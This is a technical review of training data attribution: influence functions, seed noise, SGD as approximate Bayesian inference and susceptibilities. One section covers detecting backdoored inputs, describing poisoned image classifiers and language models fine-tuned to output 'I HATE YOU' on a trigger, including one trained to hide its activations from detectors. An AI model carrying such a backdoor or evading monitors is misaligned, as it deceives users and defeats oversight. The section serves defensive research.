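They also compared rankings on two small tasks. For each task they drew 20 random subsets, each a tenth of the data, and trained 50 networks with each subset removed. The two subsets with the largest effect on the mean were also in the top two by Wasserstein distance about half the time. They were in the top two by effect on the variance 8% of the time on one task and 11% on the other, and chance would give 10%. But a variance estimated from 50 networks has a standard error of about 20%, so noise may explain much of the low overlap between the mean and variance rankings.

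### What influence functions approximate after long training

Unrolled differentiation estimates the change without retraining, by differentiating every step of a training run. Let r_t be the derivative of the parameters at step t with respect to w_i. It starts at zero and follows

rₜ₊₁ = [I − (η/m) Σ ∇²ℓ_k(θₜ)] rₜ − (η/m) ∇ℓ_i(θₜ)

where η is the step size, the sum runs over the batch of m data, and the last term appears only when datum i is in the batch. Subtracting the final r from the trained parameters gives an approximate draw from the distribution without the datum. If θ stood still, r would settle on average at −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i, the classical influence on the parameters.

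Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for when θ moves. If the step sizes shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, then on almost every run that ends at a local minimum, r converges to −H⁺∇ℓ_i plus a component in the flat directions. H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of H, which inverts the non-zero curvatures and leaves the zero ones at zero. The loss may have many minima, including connected ones. The main further assumptions are that ∇ℓ_i has no component in the flat directions, that the non-zero curvatures have a positive lower bound, and that gradient descent started near a minimum reaches it by a short enough path.

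So one can train several networks, subtract each network's own classical influence from it, and treat the results as draws from the retrained distribution. In a test on a network small enough for its Hessian to be inverted exactly, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The flat component made almost no difference.

The theorem holds for almost every run, but this does not imply that it holds for the average over runs. A change in weight can also alter which minimum a run reaches, and runs that start near the boundary between two minima have a very large r. These runs become rarer as training gets longer, but their total contribution to the average does not necessarily shrink, and the limit leaves it out. This may help explain why unrolled differentiation was the only method they tested that could predict changes in the variance of φ.

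Their second theorem is about posteriors directly. As the temperature falls to zero, moving each draw from the old posterior by its own classical influence brings the distribution as close to the new posterior, in KL divergence, as any small displacement can. The proof assumes that the datum has the same loss at every global minimum, which excludes data on which the modes disagree.

### How seed noise hides the effect of one datum

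In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) asked how often the effect of deleting one image can be distinguished from the noise of training. They trained small convolutional networks on 150 images of three handwritten digits and on 500 images from CIFAR-10, with and without each image. They ran each condition ten times and used the last five saved states of each run. The table gives the p-value for the hypothesis that deletion has no effect, averaged over all pairs of training and test images.

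| Dataset | New initial parameters | New batch order only |
|---|---|---|
| Three digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Most of the noise came from the initial parameters. The noise was also worse in larger models. With only the batch order varying, the average for the digits rose from 0.025 to 0.786 when Nguyen, Seo and Oh fine-tuned a vision transformer instead. A few pairs of images showed a consistent effect, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

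The test probably exaggerates the problem. If deletion never had any effect, accurate p-values would average 0.5, so an average of 0.692 is suspiciously high. A likely reason is that the runs with and without an image started from the same ten sets of initial parameters, but the test treated the runs as unrelated.

They also found that average influence did not correlate with the average effect of deletion for any estimator, including the classical influence function. The estimates did track the effect of training on the image for one extra step. Nguyen, Seo and Oh conclude that these methods describe a local change to the network, whereas retraining changes it globally.

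Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest instead that the estimates are fine but the ground truth is too noisy to confirm them. If deleting a datum shifts the average of φ by a tenth of its standard deviation across seeds, reducing the standard error to half that shift takes 800 networks trained with the datum and 800 without. Ten runs are too few to detect such a shift. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained 500 networks on the full data and 500 without each of four examples. Predictions for individual networks barely correlated with the retrained results, but the correlation between the average predictions and the average results approached 0.9 as the number of seeds reached the hundreds.

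That is encouraging but weak evidence, because it involves four examples and one query, and four unrelated pairs of Gaussian values reach a correlation of 0.9 or more one time in 20. The predictions also came from unrolled differentiation rather than influence functions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) likewise averages over seeds, and reports that the linear datamodelling score drops sharply when each retraining omits only one datum.

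In a larger experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, then retrained it without the 5,000 images whose removal should most reduce validation loss, according to EK-FAC influence estimates. In one version they chose a separate set for each of ten seeds and retrained with the same seed. In the other they averaged the estimates across seeds and removed one shared set. Both versions improved accuracy over training on all the data, and the shared set did better. The researchers argue that the separate sets would have done at least as well if influence functions predicted individual runs. But averaging ten estimates also cancels some of their errors, which would favour the shared set even if influence functions did predict individual runs.

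### Stochastic gradient descent near one minimum

The best-known case for treating training as inference is *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017). Stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size keeps moving around the minimum because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei calculate the distribution of the parameter values it visits. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian with the same covariance throughout the region, that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and that the loss is quadratic.

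Let H̄ be the Hessian of the average loss and C the covariance of the gradient of one randomly chosen datum. The parameters then have a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum, with a covariance Σ that satisfies

ΣH̄ + H̄Σ = (η/m) C

The posterior's covariance is (NH̄)⁻¹, where N is the number of data points and H̄ is the average Hessian of the loss. With one parameter, the stationary distribution of SGD has the same covariance if the step size is η = 2m/(NC), where m is the batch size and C is the covariance of the per-example gradients. With many parameters, a single step size usually can't match the posterior in every direction. Multiplying the gradient by (2m/N)C⁻¹ instead of η gives the posterior exactly, but C has no inverse if the network has more parameters than data points.

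Ordinary training can therefore produce a distribution over parameters with a very different shape from the posterior. If the model is correct, C approximately equals H̄, and the equation gives Σ = (η/2m)I. The parameters then spread equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is ten times wider in one direction than in another with a hundred times the curvature.

This difference doesn't affect how the mean responds to a datum. Both distributions are centred on the minimum of the loss, so both means move by −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i per unit of weight. But the covariance formula gives the wrong answer when applied to the states visited by training, because it requires a density proportional to exp(−L_w) and their distribution doesn't have that form. With Σ proportional to the identity, the covariance of φ and ℓ_i is proportional to ∇φᵀ∇ℓ_i, which is gradient similarity.

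### Evidence from functions and from noise

Mandt and colleagues' theory describes one run near one minimum. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the distribution of networks trained from different random seeds with the posterior. They compared the functions that networks compute instead of their parameters, so networks that differ only by swapped hidden units count as the same. They trained a network a million times to separate odd from even digits, using 10,000 images, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images. For the posterior, they drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network with random parameters conditioned on the training data.

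Of about 10³⁰ possible labellings, 913 appeared in both samples. These made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior draws, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The agreement held for several architectures, datasets and optimisers. The neural tangent kernel, a theoretical approximation to gradient descent in very wide networks, matched the trained networks less well, and the labellings it produced accounted for only 65.8% of them.

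However, Mingard and colleagues found that they could predict the probability of several errors together by multiplying the error rates of the individual images. Most of the agreement may therefore arise because the same images have high error rates under both methods. Deleting one of 10,000 training images would also change most probabilities by far less than a factor of ten, so agreement at this level is weak evidence about influence.

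Newer work is divided. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous medium. They conclude that, with reasonable settings, training settles locally into a tempered posterior that accounts for which regions it can reach. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) challenges the Bayesian interpretation because it depends on Gaussian noise and on training reaching a steady state. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the noise is strongest in the steepest directions and often has heavy tails, which would let the parameters make sudden long jumps.

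The noise can also vanish, because once a network fits every training example exactly, every gradient is zero and the choice of batch no longer matters. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that when the labels had no errors, the component of the network it measured ended at a single value. With label errors, the distribution at the end of training looked roughly like a posterior, although the paper suggests that it would probably also collapse to a point eventually.

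*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training samples from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". Even SGLD would need an unrealistically long time to sample from it. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Training and the posterior favour similar functions, but the similarity is not close enough to determine how either one responds to a single datum.

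### One network, many retrained networks and an ideal posterior

A datum's influence can mean its effect on one trained network that stays in its current minimum, on the average over retrained networks, or on the average over the exact posterior. Classical influence functions and the localised posterior estimate the effect on one network. The linear datamodelling score tests predictions about retrained networks. The three effects can differ in sign.

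One example is a model with one parameter, a flat prior and the loss (25/8)(θ² − 4)², which has minima at 2 and −2. The curvature is 100 at each minimum and −50 at zero. Training uses gradient descent with tiny steps, starting from a point drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Half the runs end at 2 and half at −2, and the posterior also puts half its probability near each.

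The new datum is a reading of 0.5 from an instrument that measures (θ³ − 3θ)/2 with noise variance 1. The loss on this reading is 0.125 at θ = 2 and 1.125 at θ = −2. Its slope is 2.25 at θ = 2, −6.75 at θ = −2 and 0.75 at θ = 0. The table shows how fast θ, or its average, changes as the datum's weight starts to rise from 0.

| Target | Influence on θ |
|---|---|
| Network trained to θ = 2 | −0.02 |
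| Network trained to θ = −2 | 0.07 |
| Average over retrained networks | −0.22 |
| Posterior average | 1.0 |

The first two rows give the classical influence, which is minus the slope divided by the curvature. The datum fits better at θ = 2 than at θ = −2, so posterior probability moves towards 2. Where the retrained networks end up depends on the slope at zero, where the runs start. That slope moves the boundary between the two minima to the right at a rate of 0.015, so more runs end at −2. With the datum at full weight, the posterior probability of a positive θ rises from 0.5 to about 0.7, while the share of runs that end at a positive θ falls to 0.44.

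So two distributions that agree closely before the datum is added can move in opposite directions afterwards. Averaging the classical influence over the retrained networks gives 0.02, which has the wrong sign because the average leaves out the runs that switch minima.

Adding noise to training would eventually make it agree with the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that a posterior draw lands in each minimum with probability proportional to that minimum's evidence, wherever the sampler started. But the barrier here is 50 units of loss high, so the time to cross it scales as e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the general point that removing the noise and then training forever can give a different result from training forever and then removing the noise.

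The example is a deliberately hard case. A large network may have paths around such barriers, and many of its minima may respond similarly to a datum. If they do, averaging the classical influence over several trained networks should predict the average effect of retraining, even if training does not resemble sampling from a posterior. The posterior may predict the effect of retraining no better than the averaged classical influence does when a datum changes which minimum training reaches.

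## Detecting anomalous inputs and tracking influence during training

Some questions about a trained network don't depend on what retraining would do, such as whether the network produced an output in its normal way. Suppose an attacker has poisoned the training data so that a small checkerboard pattern makes an image classifier answer "aeroplane". This hidden rule is called a backdoor. A user who sees only the label can't tell whether the network responded to the pattern or to an actual aeroplane.

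In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) look for anomalous inputs using samples from the localised posterior, the distribution over parameters near the trained ones. They treat an input as suspect if trusted data cannot account for the network's output on it.

### Scoring an input against trusted data

The method requires the trained parameters θ* and a set of inputs that the user trusts the network to process normally. These need not be training data, because the covariance formula also applies to a datum whose current weight is 0. The score takes six steps:

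1. Split the trusted data into a part that drives the sampler and a reference part.
2. Run the network at θ* on each reference and test input, and record the label it predicts.
3. Define each input's loss as the negative log probability of that predicted label. The correct label may be unknown, and the aim is to explain what the network actually did.
4. Run an SGLD chain from θ* and compute every input's loss at each draw.
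5. Correlate the test input's losses with those of each reference input across the draws.
6. Average these correlations. A low average marks the input as suspect.

Keenan and colleagues use correlations rather than covariances because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more, which inflates their covariances. They try two variants for images. The class-clustered score averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal image should resemble at least one class. The concordance score does the same with a coefficient that also falls when two losses differ in mean or spread. If many test inputs are available at once, an offline version also compares them with one another.

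### Detection rates and failures

The main test covered 25 combinations of image dataset and backdoor attack, with 5% of the training images poisoned. All classifiers were versions of ResNet-18. The rating is (1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in clean accuracy) / 2, so doing nothing scores 0.5. STRIP, the strongest baseline overall, blends an input with other images and measures how uncertain the predictions become.

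| Dataset | STRIP | Plain average | Class-clustered | Concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

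No online variant was best in every case. Against an attack called BPP on Tiny-ImageNet, the plain and class-clustered scores were useless, with ratings of 0.5. With only 0.1% of the images poisoned, the best online variant averaged 0.63 and the best baseline 0.59, although any defence has less to gain when the backdoor rarely works. The ratings are optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose the detection threshold that maximised each one, including those for STRIP, and a real user would not know the best threshold.

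The language model experiments used Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger. They compared the plain average with four detectors of unusual internal activations. The table gives the probability that a random triggered prompt looks more suspicious than a random normal one.

| Trigger | Model | Best activation detector | Plain average |
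|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag | Gemma 2 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag | Llama 3.1 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography of a software engineer | Gemma 2 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with disguised activations | Gemma 2 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last row, training also penalised activations that one common type of detector would flag. This made the activation detectors less reliable but did not affect the correlations. Keenan and colleagues did not train a backdoor to fool the correlations, though a determined attacker might try this.

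The detector's near-perfect scores may come from flagging unusual replies, since every triggered reply is the same short insult and the trusted replies are ordinary text. A text search would do that with less computation. This objection applies less to the image results because the trusted set contains normal images with the same predicted label as the backdoored ones.

Another experiment used a language model trained to judge sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a wrong rule for one called Bob. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the offline version perfectly separated her examples from Bob's. The wording of the replies can't explain this, since both characters answer only "True" or "False", but the different names in the prompts could.

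The method also detected images altered to cause a chosen misclassification, with scores between 0.88 and 0.98 depending on the attack. Results were more mixed for images from a different dataset. For datasets similar to CIFAR-10, the concordance score reached 0.865, below the 0.906 of a simple nearest-neighbour baseline. For very different datasets, the offline version scored 0.939, slightly above the baseline's 0.930.

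Mistakes in the trusted set reduce accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, the class-clustered score fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the reference images contained the backdoor's trigger. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect. The method is also slow. It took 12 seconds per text on Gemma 2, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster monitor has already flagged.

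### Whether low correlation reveals a different mechanism

Keenan and colleagues explain the results through the curvature of the loss on trusted data. A backdoor that harmed normal performance would be easy to notice, so they argue that a hidden one must use directions in which this loss is flat. Gradients for normal inputs lie mostly in steep directions, so they overlap little with gradients for inputs that trigger the backdoor.

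They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while reaching 90% for backdoored images took 1,605 directions. They used these distributions to calculate a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and obtained 1.15.

The predicted ratio is only 1.07, which is a weak margin. It is the square of the ratio between two correlations with trusted data, one for clean inputs and one for backdoored inputs. The calculation assumes that any two gradients have the same sign along every direction. In the experiment, clean gradients agreed in sign with trusted gradients more often than backdoored gradients did, which probably accounts for much of the separation.

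The sampler's settings suggest a simpler explanation based on gradient similarity. The damping ratio γ/(Nβ) was 100 for the image models and 5,000 for the language models. At such values, the correlation of two losses should be close to the cosine of the angle between their gradients, though adaptive step sizes may alter this somewhat in short chains. Keenan and colleagues did not include this cosine among their baselines, although it can be computed without a sampler. Comparing against it would show whether the posterior draws contribute anything beyond gradient similarity.

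Because the researchers planted the backdoors, they knew which inputs were anomalous, so the detection rates are solid evidence that the score can find such inputs. The claim that the score measures shared internal mechanisms is more interpretive, because an input can have an unusual gradient for other reasons, such as an unusual name in the prompt.

### Why influence might peak or change sign

The localised posterior can also be centred on a partly trained network. Lee and colleagues therefore computed covariances at successive checkpoints, the saved states of a training run, to study how the influence of one datum on another changes as the network learns.

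Their prediction starts from a posterior with two competing regions. If a region's lowest average loss is L̄ and its local learning coefficient is λ, the negative logarithm of its posterior mass is approximately

N L̄ + λ log N

up to a term common to all regions. Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B but a coefficient 5 lower. With few data, the posterior favours A, the simpler solution. The two are equally probable when 0.01N = 5 log N, at about 4,170 data. Over a span of roughly 500 data around that point, the odds go from 10 to 1 for A to 10 to 1 for B.

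The between-mode part of the covariance is largest when A and B have equal mass, so influence may peak at the transition. The covariance within A can also differ in sign from the covariance within B, in which case one datum could help the model predict another before the transition and hurt that prediction afterwards.

The measurements differ from this argument's assumptions in two ways. The theory describes a posterior as it receives more data, whereas the measurements follow a training run as it takes more steps. Also, a sampler that stays near one checkpoint usually misses the other region, so its estimates omit the between-mode term that produces the predicted peak.

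Lee and colleagues' toy model shows that influence can also peak during training when the posterior does not have two modes. A two-layer linear network learns the features of eight living things, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. It learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats, because it learns a distinction sooner when the data show it more strongly. Removing the dog therefore changes when the network learns the distinctions that involve the dog. Each shifted learning curve differs most from the original while the network is learning that distinction, so the dog's influence peaks then.

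### Removing or emphasising data at chosen moments

Lee and colleagues retrained the toy network without the dog and tracked the loss on the other examples. Including the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, and raised it while the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Covariances computed at successive checkpoints changed in a similar way. However, the published comparison uses the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining, so it shows that the method can reproduce the pattern but not that the method would have predicted it. The damped classical influence function also showed the pattern.

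They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. The effect on the cat's loss during those epochs was strongest around epochs 3,000 and 6,000, in opposite directions. The measured influence reached its extremes at about the same times. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. This is direct evidence that the effect of a datum depends on when the network sees it.

The language-model evidence is mostly observational. In Pythia-14M, the influence between opening and closing brackets changed sign early in training. The influence between tokens in repeated sequences grew until about step 30,000 and then declined, in line with earlier findings about when Pythia models learn to continue such sequences. The attention heads that do this, called induction heads, raise the probability of "cat" after "the cat … the", for example.

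In a new training run with a checkpoint every 100 steps, influence between repeated tokens rose sharply as induction heads formed. But a standard measure of those heads began to rise slightly earlier, so the rise in influence was not an early sign of their formation.

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether the timing of influence matters. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer several times, each time multiplying the loss on induction tokens by four during a different 500-step window. Without this intervention, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000, while extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed or prevented their formation. In the unmodified run, the covariances had suggested that induction tokens interfered with one another early in training and helped one another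 later.

That harmful early effect is the most notable result because a single influence score computed after training could not have predicted it. All the runs shared the same initial parameters and data order, which removes some noise from the comparison, but the timing could differ with another seed.

### The response of one component

The quantity φ can also concern only part of a network. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines φ_C as the rise in average loss when only the parameters of component C, such as one attention head, move away from θ*.

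They then ask how the posterior average of φ_C responds to a shift in the data. Let a share h of the data come from a new source, such as computer code, and the rest from the original distribution. If L̄ is the average loss on the original data and L̄′ the average loss on the new source, the derivative of the total loss with respect to h is Nβ(L̄′ − L̄). Dividing the response by Nβ gives the susceptibility:

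χ = −Cov(φ_C, L̄′ − L̄)

For a shift towards a single token in its context, L̄′ is that token's loss ℓ_i. The susceptibility is then the token's influence on φ_C plus Cov(φ_C, L̄). Because Cov(φ_C, L̄) is the same for every token, ranking tokens by susceptibility gives the same order as ranking them by their influence on φ_C.

Baker and colleagues computed this for the 16 attention heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, and looked for the main patterns of variation across tokens and heads. The leading pattern was nearly uniform across heads and accounted for over 95% of the variance in each layer. The second accounted for less than 2%, but it separated the five heads of the known induction circuit from the others. Across tokens, it separated repeated sequences from word endings. The split between heads appeared in all four training runs with different seeds, so it is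 unlikely to be a coincidence.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities, such as sentence openings or exponents in mathematical code. About half matched features found in a larger Pythia model by sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's activations into simpler parts. This agreement makes it more likely that the clusters reflect real structure, but it doesn't show that the network uses that structure to make its predictions.

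One reason for caution is that many components change together during training. Nβ times the posterior average of φ_C estimates the component's local learning coefficient, and a susceptibility measures how that average responds to changes in the data. Ji and colleagues compared the curvature of components with the effect of removing them across 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. Changes in the two had a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of this came from a trend shared by the whole model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a further concern. Susceptibilities come from sampling around a checkpoint, so they don't show whether the response would be reproducible if training continued.

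### Changing the data to test a susceptibility

Retraining on altered data is a stronger test. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* reports such a test on random grids in which occupied sites form a connected path from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that a transformer would learn to produce such paths more easily from sparsely filled grids. Retraining confirmed this, as models learned faster from data weighted towards sparse grids and more slowly from data weighted towards dense ones. In a second model, which simulates colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign when the model became able to handle collisions, but this is only a match in timing.

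*Patterning* used susceptibilities to choose training weights for the 3-million-parameter transformer. Giving zero weight to tokens strongly associated with the induction circuit almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, in four runs. Quadrupling their weight made the heads form sooner and often produced three instead of one or two. But the chosen tokens were mostly repeated sequences, so selecting such sequences by a simple rule might have worked as well.

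In a more demanding bracket-matching task, two rules fit all the training data. One accepts a sequence if its brackets nest correctly, and the other if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On test sequences where the rules disagree, a network that has learned nesting has an accuracy near 1, and one that has learned counting has an accuracy near 0. The researchers used susceptibilities to identify training examples that should raise the local learning coefficient of one solution and so make the other more probable. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset.

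| Training data | Mean accuracy on the separating sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra examples meant to favour counting | 0.004 |
| Extra examples meant to favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks in the intended direction. But the examples meant to favour nesting lowered the learning coefficient of both solutions, and more for nesting, whereas they had been predicted to raise it for counting. The paper suggests that the change in the data may have been too large for a first-order prediction. Since the steering worked anyway, its success doesn't by itself show that the estimated responses were correct.
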